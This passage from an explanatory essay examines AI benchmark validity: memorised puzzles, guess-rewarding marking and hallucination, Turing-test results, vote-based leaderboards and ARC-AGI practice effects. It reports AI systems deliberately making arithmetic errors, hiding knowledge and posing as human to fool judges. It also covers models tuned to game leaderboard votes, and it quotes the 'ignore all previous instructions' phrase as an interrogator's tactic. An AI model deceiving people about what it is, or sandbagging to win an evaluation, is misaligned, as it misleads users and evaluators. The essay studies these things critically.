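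Some designers now run these checks on their own benchmarks. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a set of image questions in Polish, tests models once without the image and once without the question. In the second test, a model must choose an answer from the image and the options alone, which would expose the kind of clue that spoiled RAVEN.

### Famous puzzles made easy

A question can also have a shortcut because it is famous. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. They called these versions "unpuzzles".

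One of the originals concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero together, so their difference must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

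The unpuzzle raises the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15, which equals the number of yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. This version is easy, but a model that has memorized the original may still answer "no".

Malek and colleagues also tested whether the models could solve the easy problems when the text no longer resembled the original puzzles. They reworded 64 unpuzzles with simple answers, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

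| Model | 97 famous puzzles | Their 97 easy versions | 64 easy versions | The same 64, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did worse on the 97 easy versions than on the famous puzzles, which is hard to explain if their scores on the famous ones came from reasoning alone. Every model also improved when the easy problems no longer resembled the originals, so recall must be at least part of the cause. It may not be the only cause, because o1 still failed about four in ten of the reworded problems. Some models may also have assumed the question contained a typing error and answered the famous puzzle instead, which might be reasonable in conversation but was wrong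 here.

The written solutions support the recall explanation. Human markers found material that belonged to the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the easy versions, and 22 of the 38 were wrong answers that followed the original solution almost exactly. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 began the famous proof of impossibility, found that it did not work with the new numbers, and correctly concluded that the answer was "yes", but did not show how the chameleons could do it. A marker who looked only at the final answer would have given it full credit.

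It is uncertain whether the strongest models of late 2026 still fail. The newest models that Malek and colleagues tested were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. The newer models in the study generally did better, and on the 64 problems with simple answers, o3 scored 73 percent on the famous puzzles and 75 percent on the easy versions. The gap may have closed since then. But the unpuzzles are public, and a newer model may have seen them in training, so a fair test would need newly altered puzzles.

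### What the marking rule rewards

Even a well-written question can reward the wrong thing if the marking is poor. The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. In their audit of image benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that none of 12 models ever answered correctly. Human checkers found that 27.8 percent of these were faulty, because the official answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the marking software could not recognise a correct answer in a different form. When the key is wrong, a model that has memorised it scores higher on that question than one that reasons well.

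A more widespread problem arises when a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. Guessing then raises the expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, a random date has about one chance in 365 of earning a mark, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models continue to make confident false statements, known as hallucinations. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, most mark answers only as right or wrong. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gives only partial credit.

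Their remedy is to tell the model how sure it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty to match. Let t be the required level of confidence. A right answer earns 1 mark, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) marks. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected mark for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 marks. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model that is 50 percent sure can expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 marks, so it should say that it does not know. A model that is 90 percent sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 marks, so it should answer. If t is zero, there is no penalty, and any guess is better than not answering.

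The same formula gives the penalty that cancels the benefit of blind guessing on a multiple-choice test. With n options, a random guess is right with probability 1/n. Setting t to 1/n makes the penalty 1/(n − 1), or a quarter of a mark for five options, so guessing gains nothing on average. Sanghi and Dowe's program would then have earned nothing, on average, for the questions it could not read. Kalai and colleagues mention human exams with some kind of penalty for wrong answers, such as India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

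The marking rule can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer 52 percent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. If each right answer earns one mark and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 over 100 questions and the GPT-5 model scores −4.

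Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether accuracy marking would discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. They had each model answer 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and judge whether its two answers to each question agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and if not, it declined to answer. This method reduced wrong answers in all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), but it also lowered their accuracy because some of the discarded answers were right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent. With a one-mark penalty for errors, however, the method raised GPT-5's average mark per question from 0.05 to 0.28.

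The experiment shows that a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject a useful fix. It does not show that any developer has done so, or how many of today's errors result from such choices. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, also give a cause unrelated to marking. Language models first learn to predict text, and the researchers' mathematical analysis implies that this produces errors about facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, and accuracy marking may explain why it does not reduce them further.

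In another version of the 2026 experiment, each question came with the marking rule. The method for reducing errors then improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. It also improved them when there was no penalty, in which case the models chose the better of their two answers instead of declining. But the models remained overconfident. Without the method, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 marks, so they would have done better to decline every question.

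There are reasonable objections to stating the rule. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use. Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves no room for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1987, but check". The size of the penalty is partly arbitrary, since a wrong answer about the load limit of a lift matters more than one about what an acronym stands for. Penalties also change what a test measures. Two models with the same knowledge can get different scores if one is better at predicting its own errors. This ability is valuable, but anyone who wants to measure knowledge or reasoning alone must report it separately.

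At least one prominent benchmark now penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, for the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models lose points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch only three models scored above zero, the best with 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page now lists GPT-6 Astra first, with 44. The benchmark is also one of the ten tests in the company's main index of AI capability, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. They wanted penalties in the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucinations is easy to ignore. But the same index includes Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks in their survey that gave no credit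 for "I don't know".

Models rank differently on AA-Omniscience depending on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers, 67 percent, but scores 43 on the main index, one point behind GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the best rate, at 1 percent. A model that declined every question would do even better, with a rate of zero.

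## Human judges and what the Turing test rewards

Unlike a test of factual knowledge, an open conversation cannot have an answer key, so a person has to judge it. The best-known test of this kind is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In his first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by sending them written questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers use today, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

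Turing preferred this game to the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. People can disagree endlessly about what "think" means, but the game produces a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* stresses that he took conversing as well as we do to be good grounds for thinking a machine intelligent, not a requirement for intelligence. A machine that can't do it may still be intelligent. Written messages keep the machine's body and voice out of the comparison, which still matters. In a spoken version reported in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best English-speaking system for a human 37.8 percent of the time, and real people 86.7 percent of the time.

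A machine's score in the Turing test depends on a judge's impression, so it can gain by hiding what it does well, as Turing knew. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would earn the mark in an arithmetic test, but here it would reveal the machine to the judge.

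### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, conversed by finding keywords in what a person typed and fitting them into stock replies. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If someone mentioned their mother, it could ask to hear more about the family. A therapist can ask such questions without knowing anything about the subject, so the program did well by keeping the other person talking.

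ELIZA fools some people even when they are trying to catch a machine, which Weizenbaum's users were not. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* describes a public test in 2023 in which judges took ELIZA for a human in 27 percent of games and GPT-3.5, a far more capable language model, in 14 percent. The judges recognised real people as human 63 percent of the time.

From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize gave programmers a reason to build chatbots for the test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the best chatbot each year won a few thousand dollars, but nobody ever claimed the $25,000 and $100,000 prizes for passing. At the first contest, a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges. Its assigned topic was "whimsical conversation", so a reply that made no sense could pass as a joke. Three judges at the same contest mistook a human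 Shakespeare expert for a computer because they thought no person could know so much. Later entrants mostly aimed for the small annual prize, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that fairly simple questions exposed their programs.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 percent of judges at an event in 2014. Judges could attribute its poor English and ignorance to the boy's age and nationality, so the program scored well by lowering their expectations. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, citing Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Turing made that prediction as a forecast of progress and never proposed it as a pass mark.

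### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; results first released in 2025) reports a much fairer trial of modern language models. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was human and why. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

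The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the basic instructions, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave it information about the game and recent news. In a second version, they added the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen the persona and the two models after trying five sets of instructions and seven models, so they too had targeted the test. The baselines were ELIZA and the older GPT-4o, which was not given the persona.

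The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human. At 50 percent, they could not tell the two apart.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
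| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making it any better at reasoning. GPT-4o can write software and answer university exam questions, yet it did no better than a keyword program from the 1960s (bottom two rows). A low score on this test is therefore very weak evidence that a system lacks intelligence.

Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, so they were mostly not testing intelligence in the usual sense. They most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27 percent) and the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human, so a model that hides its knowledge removes a useful clue. Interrogators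 were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not invalidate the pass, since every program needs instructions. They add that superficial tricks cannot explain the pass, because the model has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. The first point is fair, since keeping up a character through unpredictable questions takes considerable skill with language, and no set of instructions would let ELIZA do it. The second is weaker, because if judges rely on a superficial cue such as slang, a model that supplies it can beat a real person who doesn't. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

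In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. A newer model seems to have narrowed that gap. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish and asked a language model to write the instructions for the impostor. The instructions were to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and they specified that the aim was not to seem intelligent or helpful. ChatGPT 5.2 passed with these instructions. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

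### Longer tests and better judges

Five-minute games give interrogators little time to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 new participants and 15-minute games. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17 percent. The longer games did not help people identify the persona-prompted models, although nobody knows how GPT-4.5 would have done.

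Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, and only one interrogator in 37 games mistook the machine for the person. They conclude that claims of a pass are premature and that short games may explain the earlier results. But they tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, and interrogators in San Diego correctly identified GPT-4o about four times in five within five minutes. The choice of model and its instructions could explain much of the difference. The Finnish games also had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, yet ChatGPT 5.2 passed. That study also has weaknesses, because the judges asked only about five questions each, the software matched the length of the model's answers to the human's, and with so few verdicts the judges' true accuracy could have been as high as two in three.

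Motivation may matter as much as time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, compared a two-minute test in which the tester chatted only with an AI to a stricter five-minute test in which the tester spoke to a person and an AI at once. In the stricter test, the tester and the other person both earned a bonus if the tester correctly identified which was which. An ordinary language model passed the simple test and failed the strict one, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show which change made the difference. They also argue that no machine should ever seem more human than real people, so a success rate above 50 percent is a sign of a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen's explanation for such rates is that judges compare each witness with a mental picture of how people and machines behave, and a machine can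 fit the human picture better than a real person does.

Those mental pictures go out of date. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments, of which only 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed 3,824 people pairs of correct answers to questions about short social stories, with one answer in each pair written by a person and the other by a GPT model. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's. GPT-5's were not, but judges still gave weight to length and made little use of typing errors and punctuation, which did differ between GPT-5 and people. They still beat chance, though by less than with GPT-4. A simple statistical model using twelve features of the text could tell GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 percent accuracy,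 so the judges missed much of what would have identified the machine.

### Chat leaderboards ranked by votes

The same thing can happen when people judge which answer is better instead of which is human. Chatbot Arena, a website that Berkeley researchers launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, shows a visitor two anonymous models' answers to the same question and asks for a vote. It converts the votes into ratings, R, so that the expected chance of model A beating model B is

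1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. The visitor may have no way of checking either answer, so a long, well-formatted or friendly reply can beat a more accurate one.

In August 2024 the site's operators estimated this effect by adding answer length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, to the calculation. Length mattered most. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction helps, but it can also remove some of the credit that long answers earn by containing more useful information. It also does not account for anything the operators did not include, such as flattery.

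A dispute in April 2025 showed how far targeting these votes could raise a model's rank. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for its new Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place, but the model on the site was an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the operators added the version Meta had released to the public, it ranked 32nd. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Meta said in its defence that it often experiments with custom versions.

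*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Testing many versions and publishing the best inflates a score even if none of them is tuned for votes. If the ratings of 27 equally good models had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated model would appear about 20 points better than it was. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. Votes are good evidence of that preference but weaker evidence of reasoning, especially on questions the voters could not answer themselves. The site later applied its style correction by default.

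### Could a skilled judge rule out tricks?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that nothing could pass an unrestricted Turing test without being able to do countless other intelligent things. Even a short question can draw on a great deal of knowledge. If a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, working out who "they" are requires some knowledge of committees, protests and politics. An interrogator can keep inventing such questions, so a store of prepared replies would soon run out.

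Another philosopher, Ned Block, had imagined a machine that got round this by storing every sensible conversation of a given length and looking up its next line. It would pass without any intelligence, so passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But nobody could build the machine, because even with just 100 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, it would have to store 10^40 conversations. Dennett's defence is therefore strong against simple tricks, provided the interrogator is skilled and free to ask anything. ELIZA's users and the Loebner judges with their assigned topics didn't meet those conditions, and paid strangers making small talk for five minutes hardly meet them either.

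But a judge can be very good at spotting machines without testing intelligence. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to automated judges. The persona cut the human interrogators' accuracy on these games from 68.5 to 39.9 percent, and that of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 from 95.8 to 59.0 percent. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI-written text, was right 89 percent of the time overall, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. But it was right only 59 percent of the time against ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 identified every time. With GPTZero as the judge, ELIZA would look more human than GPT-4.5. A stricter judge makes the test harder to pass, but passing supports Dennett's conclusion only if the judge's questions require thought to answer.

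Critics object to the test's goal. Chollet told Communications of the ACM that the test is "about deceiving people into believing they're talking to a human". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that an honest machine would fail at once, because the interrogator need only ask whether it is a machine. Defenders can reply that Turing never treated failure as proof of anything, but a developer who wants to pass still has to build a system that lies about what it is.

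Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, proposes placing the AI in an existing human community, such as a group that regularly works together online, without telling the members about the test. The AI passes if they have not identified it as a computer after enough interaction. Pantsar adds that developers should not build the system to pass, which is also Armstrong's condition for trusting a result. The members would see the system do ordinary work over a long period and would not be looking for typing errors. But deception remains part of the test, because a system that openly said it was an AI would fail.

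"The next Turing tests", an August 2026 article in *Science*, drops imitation as the goal. Its seven authors include Umang Bhatt of the University of Cambridge and José Hernández-Orallo, who had earlier argued against giving machines IQ tests. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge AI centre, they want evaluators to ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or leaves them dependent, and whether its use benefits society. A system would gain nothing on these measures by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. The measures would take much longer to apply than a five-minute chat, since a loss of skill among users may take years to appear. They also would not produce a single score for general intelligence, but the authors would not regard that as a loss because they reject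 the idea of a single scale leading up to human level and beyond.

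## Practice on look-alike tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to be a test that nobody could prepare for. He released it in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and software checks whether every cell of the answer is right. ARC-AGI-2, a harder test in the same format, followed in March 2025. By late 2026 AI systems had nearly mastered both, and the organisers believe that practice on similar puzzles helped.

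### A small task

Each task, as described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), has at least two example pairs, most often three. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule, apply it to a new input and draw the output. This should require only knowledge that children have by about the age of four, such as what an object is or how to count a few things.

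The table shows a small task modelled on one of the public ones. People see colours, but most AI systems receive numbers that stand for the colours. Here 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green, 4 is yellow and 5 is grey.

| Row | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | New input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 | 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 |
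| Middle | 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 | 0 0 5 | 3 3 3 | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 |
| Bottom | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 | 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 | 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 |

Each input row has one grey cell. The whole row turns red if that cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle, and green if it is on the right. A solver could also get full marks by treating the examples as a list of three rows and their replacements, without any concept of left or right.

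The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run competitions on the test, publishes some tasks and withholds others. The public training tasks teach the format and the basic concepts. The foundation scores commercial models on a semi-private set, which could leak because the tasks pass through the companies' servers. It judges the competitions on a fully private set, which has 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2. To make sure the tasks were fair, the foundation gave each ARC-AGI-2 task to between two and ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them solved.

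In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it expected this design to defeat memorising because a system cannot look up the answer to a task that exists nowhere else, and a handful of examples is too few for the usual kind of statistical learning. This argument is sound for a system that stores whole tasks, but weaker for one that stores the parts from which people build tasks.

### From program search to reasoning models

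The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by brute force, using a library of simple hand-written grid operations. These might include rotating the grid, cropping it to the largest object and filling an enclosed space. The program tries one sequence after another until it finds one that turns every example input into the right output, then runs that sequence on the new input. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three, which a computer can check quickly, but ten billion sequences of five. The score therefore rewarded fast search and the programmer's good guesses about which operations the hidden tasks would need.

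Brute-force search dominated for about three years. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet reports that the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4o scored zero in 2020 and 5 percent in 2024, respectively, while basic search could reach up to 50 percent.

The 2024 competition produced a different method, test-time training, which scored 53.5 percent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. A neural network normally stops learning before the test begins, but with test-time training it keeps learning during the test, separately for each task. The software can hide one of the example outputs, have the network predict it from the other examples, and adjust the network to reduce its error. Because three examples are very few, the software also makes variants of the task. Rotating every grid in the small task above by a quarter turn gives a task about columns instead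 of rows, and swapping red for blue throughout gives another variant. After practising on these variants, the network answers the real question.

Test-time training comes closer than brute-force search to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the network learns something from a new task's examples. But its developers had already fine-tuned the network on ARC-style puzzles, and they chose ways to create variants of the examples, such as rotation, that suit coloured grids but would not work on text such as a legal contract.

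In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 semi-private tasks, making six attempts per task before settling on an answer, at a retail price of about $26 per task. With 1,024 attempts per task and about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 percent, at about $4,560 per task. People would do the tasks for about $5 each. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, because no amount of extra computing would have let GPT-4 do the same. He speculated that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning. He also said that o3 had not reached human-level general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

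OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed because those tasks exist for practice. When the results came out, ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much of the score came from practice. By then, a large combination of low-compute competition entries could score 81 percent on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, between o3's two results, but nobody thought those entries marked a turning point in AI.

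Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2, which requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with 24 percent. Its model had 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small for a language model. The team generated many synthetic tasks for the model to practise on and also used test-time training. Commercial models scored higher when run with special software called a harness. According to Chollet and colleagues, a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 percent, at about 38 times the cost per task.

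Later systems have surpassed these results. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a December 2025 announcement by ARC Prize that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows GPT-5.6 above 90 percent on both tests by July 2026, and GPT-6.2 at 98.5 and 95.8 percent in November. The competition entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, caught up too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and the best scored 91.25 percent.

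One of the top-ranked 2026 systems returned to program search in a new form. Several copies of an open language model each write a program for the task's rule and test it, then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). The programmer of 2020 had to guess which operations would be useful, but a language model can write new ones for each task. The system scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, and Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single one.

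### Tiny models that solve little else

Some ARC systems are very small. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than NVARC's model. It starts with a rough answer and revises it for up to 16 rounds. It scores 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that scored about the same on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after an hour and a half of training on a single graphics card.

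The Tiny Recursive Model scores far higher than GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, but its developer never trained it on language, while GPT-4o can translate a letter or write software. The comparison shows that a system can do fairly well on ARC without the broad competence people usually expect of an AI that has passed an intelligence test, though it doesn't show that the tiny model's skill is fake.

The skill also seems to transfer poorly to slightly different puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 ARC-style tasks for *ConceptARC at Scale*. A Tiny Recursive Model trained from scratch on generated tasks solved only 7 percent of the test grids, while the best open language model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two models were trained very differently and the set-up may have suited one better.

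CompressARC, a network with just 76,000 parameters, starts from random numbers and trains for about 20 minutes on only the task it has to solve. It solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks this way. Practice on look-alike tasks cannot explain this score, because the network has never seen another puzzle. Any advantage it starts with must come from the network design that its makers chose. Its score is therefore reasonable evidence that it learns from very few examples, although only in coloured grids.

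### How practice makes a new task familiar

Large models can practise on ARC far more than any competition team in 2020 could. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent ARC-style tasks and solve them. Software can easily check each solution by testing whether the proposed rule reproduces the example grids. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the cycle over millions of tasks.

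The foundation calls this a dense sampling of the space of possible tasks. A private task may still be unique, but the model has practised on so many others that some are bound to be similar, which leaves it little to work out during the test.

The generator that Mondorf and colleagues built shows why practising on look-alike tasks is feasible. It makes each task from a layout, a selector and an action. In one task, the layout is a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers in and around it, the selector picks the markers inside the rectangle, and the action turns them green. If the selector instead picks objects above some other object, the task has a different rule. With 50 options for each part, there would be up to 125,000 combinations. A model that had practised on a tenth of them could be given a combination it had never seen and still have practised each of its three parts. The generator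 can also express every task in ConceptARC, an earlier set of 160 handmade puzzles, though its builders had access to those tasks when they designed it. ARC's own tasks are more varied and would be harder to cover.

Practice on look-alike tasks teaches a model to find rules in grids, not just to recall answers. This is a real skill, and a model needs it even for a task that closely resembles one it knows, but it is narrower than fluid intelligence. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't remove the benefit of practice, because secret tasks made in the same way as the public ones still resemble them. People benefit in the same way when they retake an intelligence test with superficially new questions.

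### Gemini's colour code

The foundation believes that developers' models have had such dense practice on ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. ARC Prize (2025) found one piece of evidence when testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. The model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for, yet the model matched both numbers to the colours ARC uses.

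The model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training and recognised the format. If it had matched ARC's ten colours to the ten digits at random, it would have got these two colours right once in 90 tries, and it had no obvious reason to use colours at all.

ARC's public tasks have been online since 2019, along with papers and programs about them, so a model could learn the code from ordinary web pages. The quoted words do not show that Google generated look-alike tasks, that the model had seen any private task, or that knowing the colours helped it find the answer. ARC Prize says it cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

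A small experiment comes closer to measuring the effect. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits in the tasks with symbols such as "!" and "?" and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's score on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell by 6 and 10 points from about 23 percent.

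The 14-point drop suggests that some of the model's success depended on the familiar notation. Language models also see many more tables of numbers than of punctuation marks and may read the numbers better, which could explain part of the drop. The model kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so the notation cannot explain most of its success. But changing the symbols would not remove the benefit of practising on similar rules, so the experiment leaves the effect of dense sampling largely unmeasured.

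### Whether models find the intended rule

The main part of the same study examined how models reach their answers. It used ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) and grouped by idea, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". For these puzzles to have construct validity, a model that solves the ones about "above and below" should do so by identifying what is above and what is below.

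Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to give both the answer grid and the rule in words. They sorted these rules, along with rules that people had written in an earlier study, into those that matched what the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The numbers in the puzzle only stand for colours, so the designers never meant their size to matter. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the numbers that appear least often, sorting them, and taking the second smallest. On a row such as 2 5 8, both rules give 5, but on 5 2 8 the middle number is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5.

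The table shows results for models that received the grids as numbers and could run Python programs. The last four columns cover only the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
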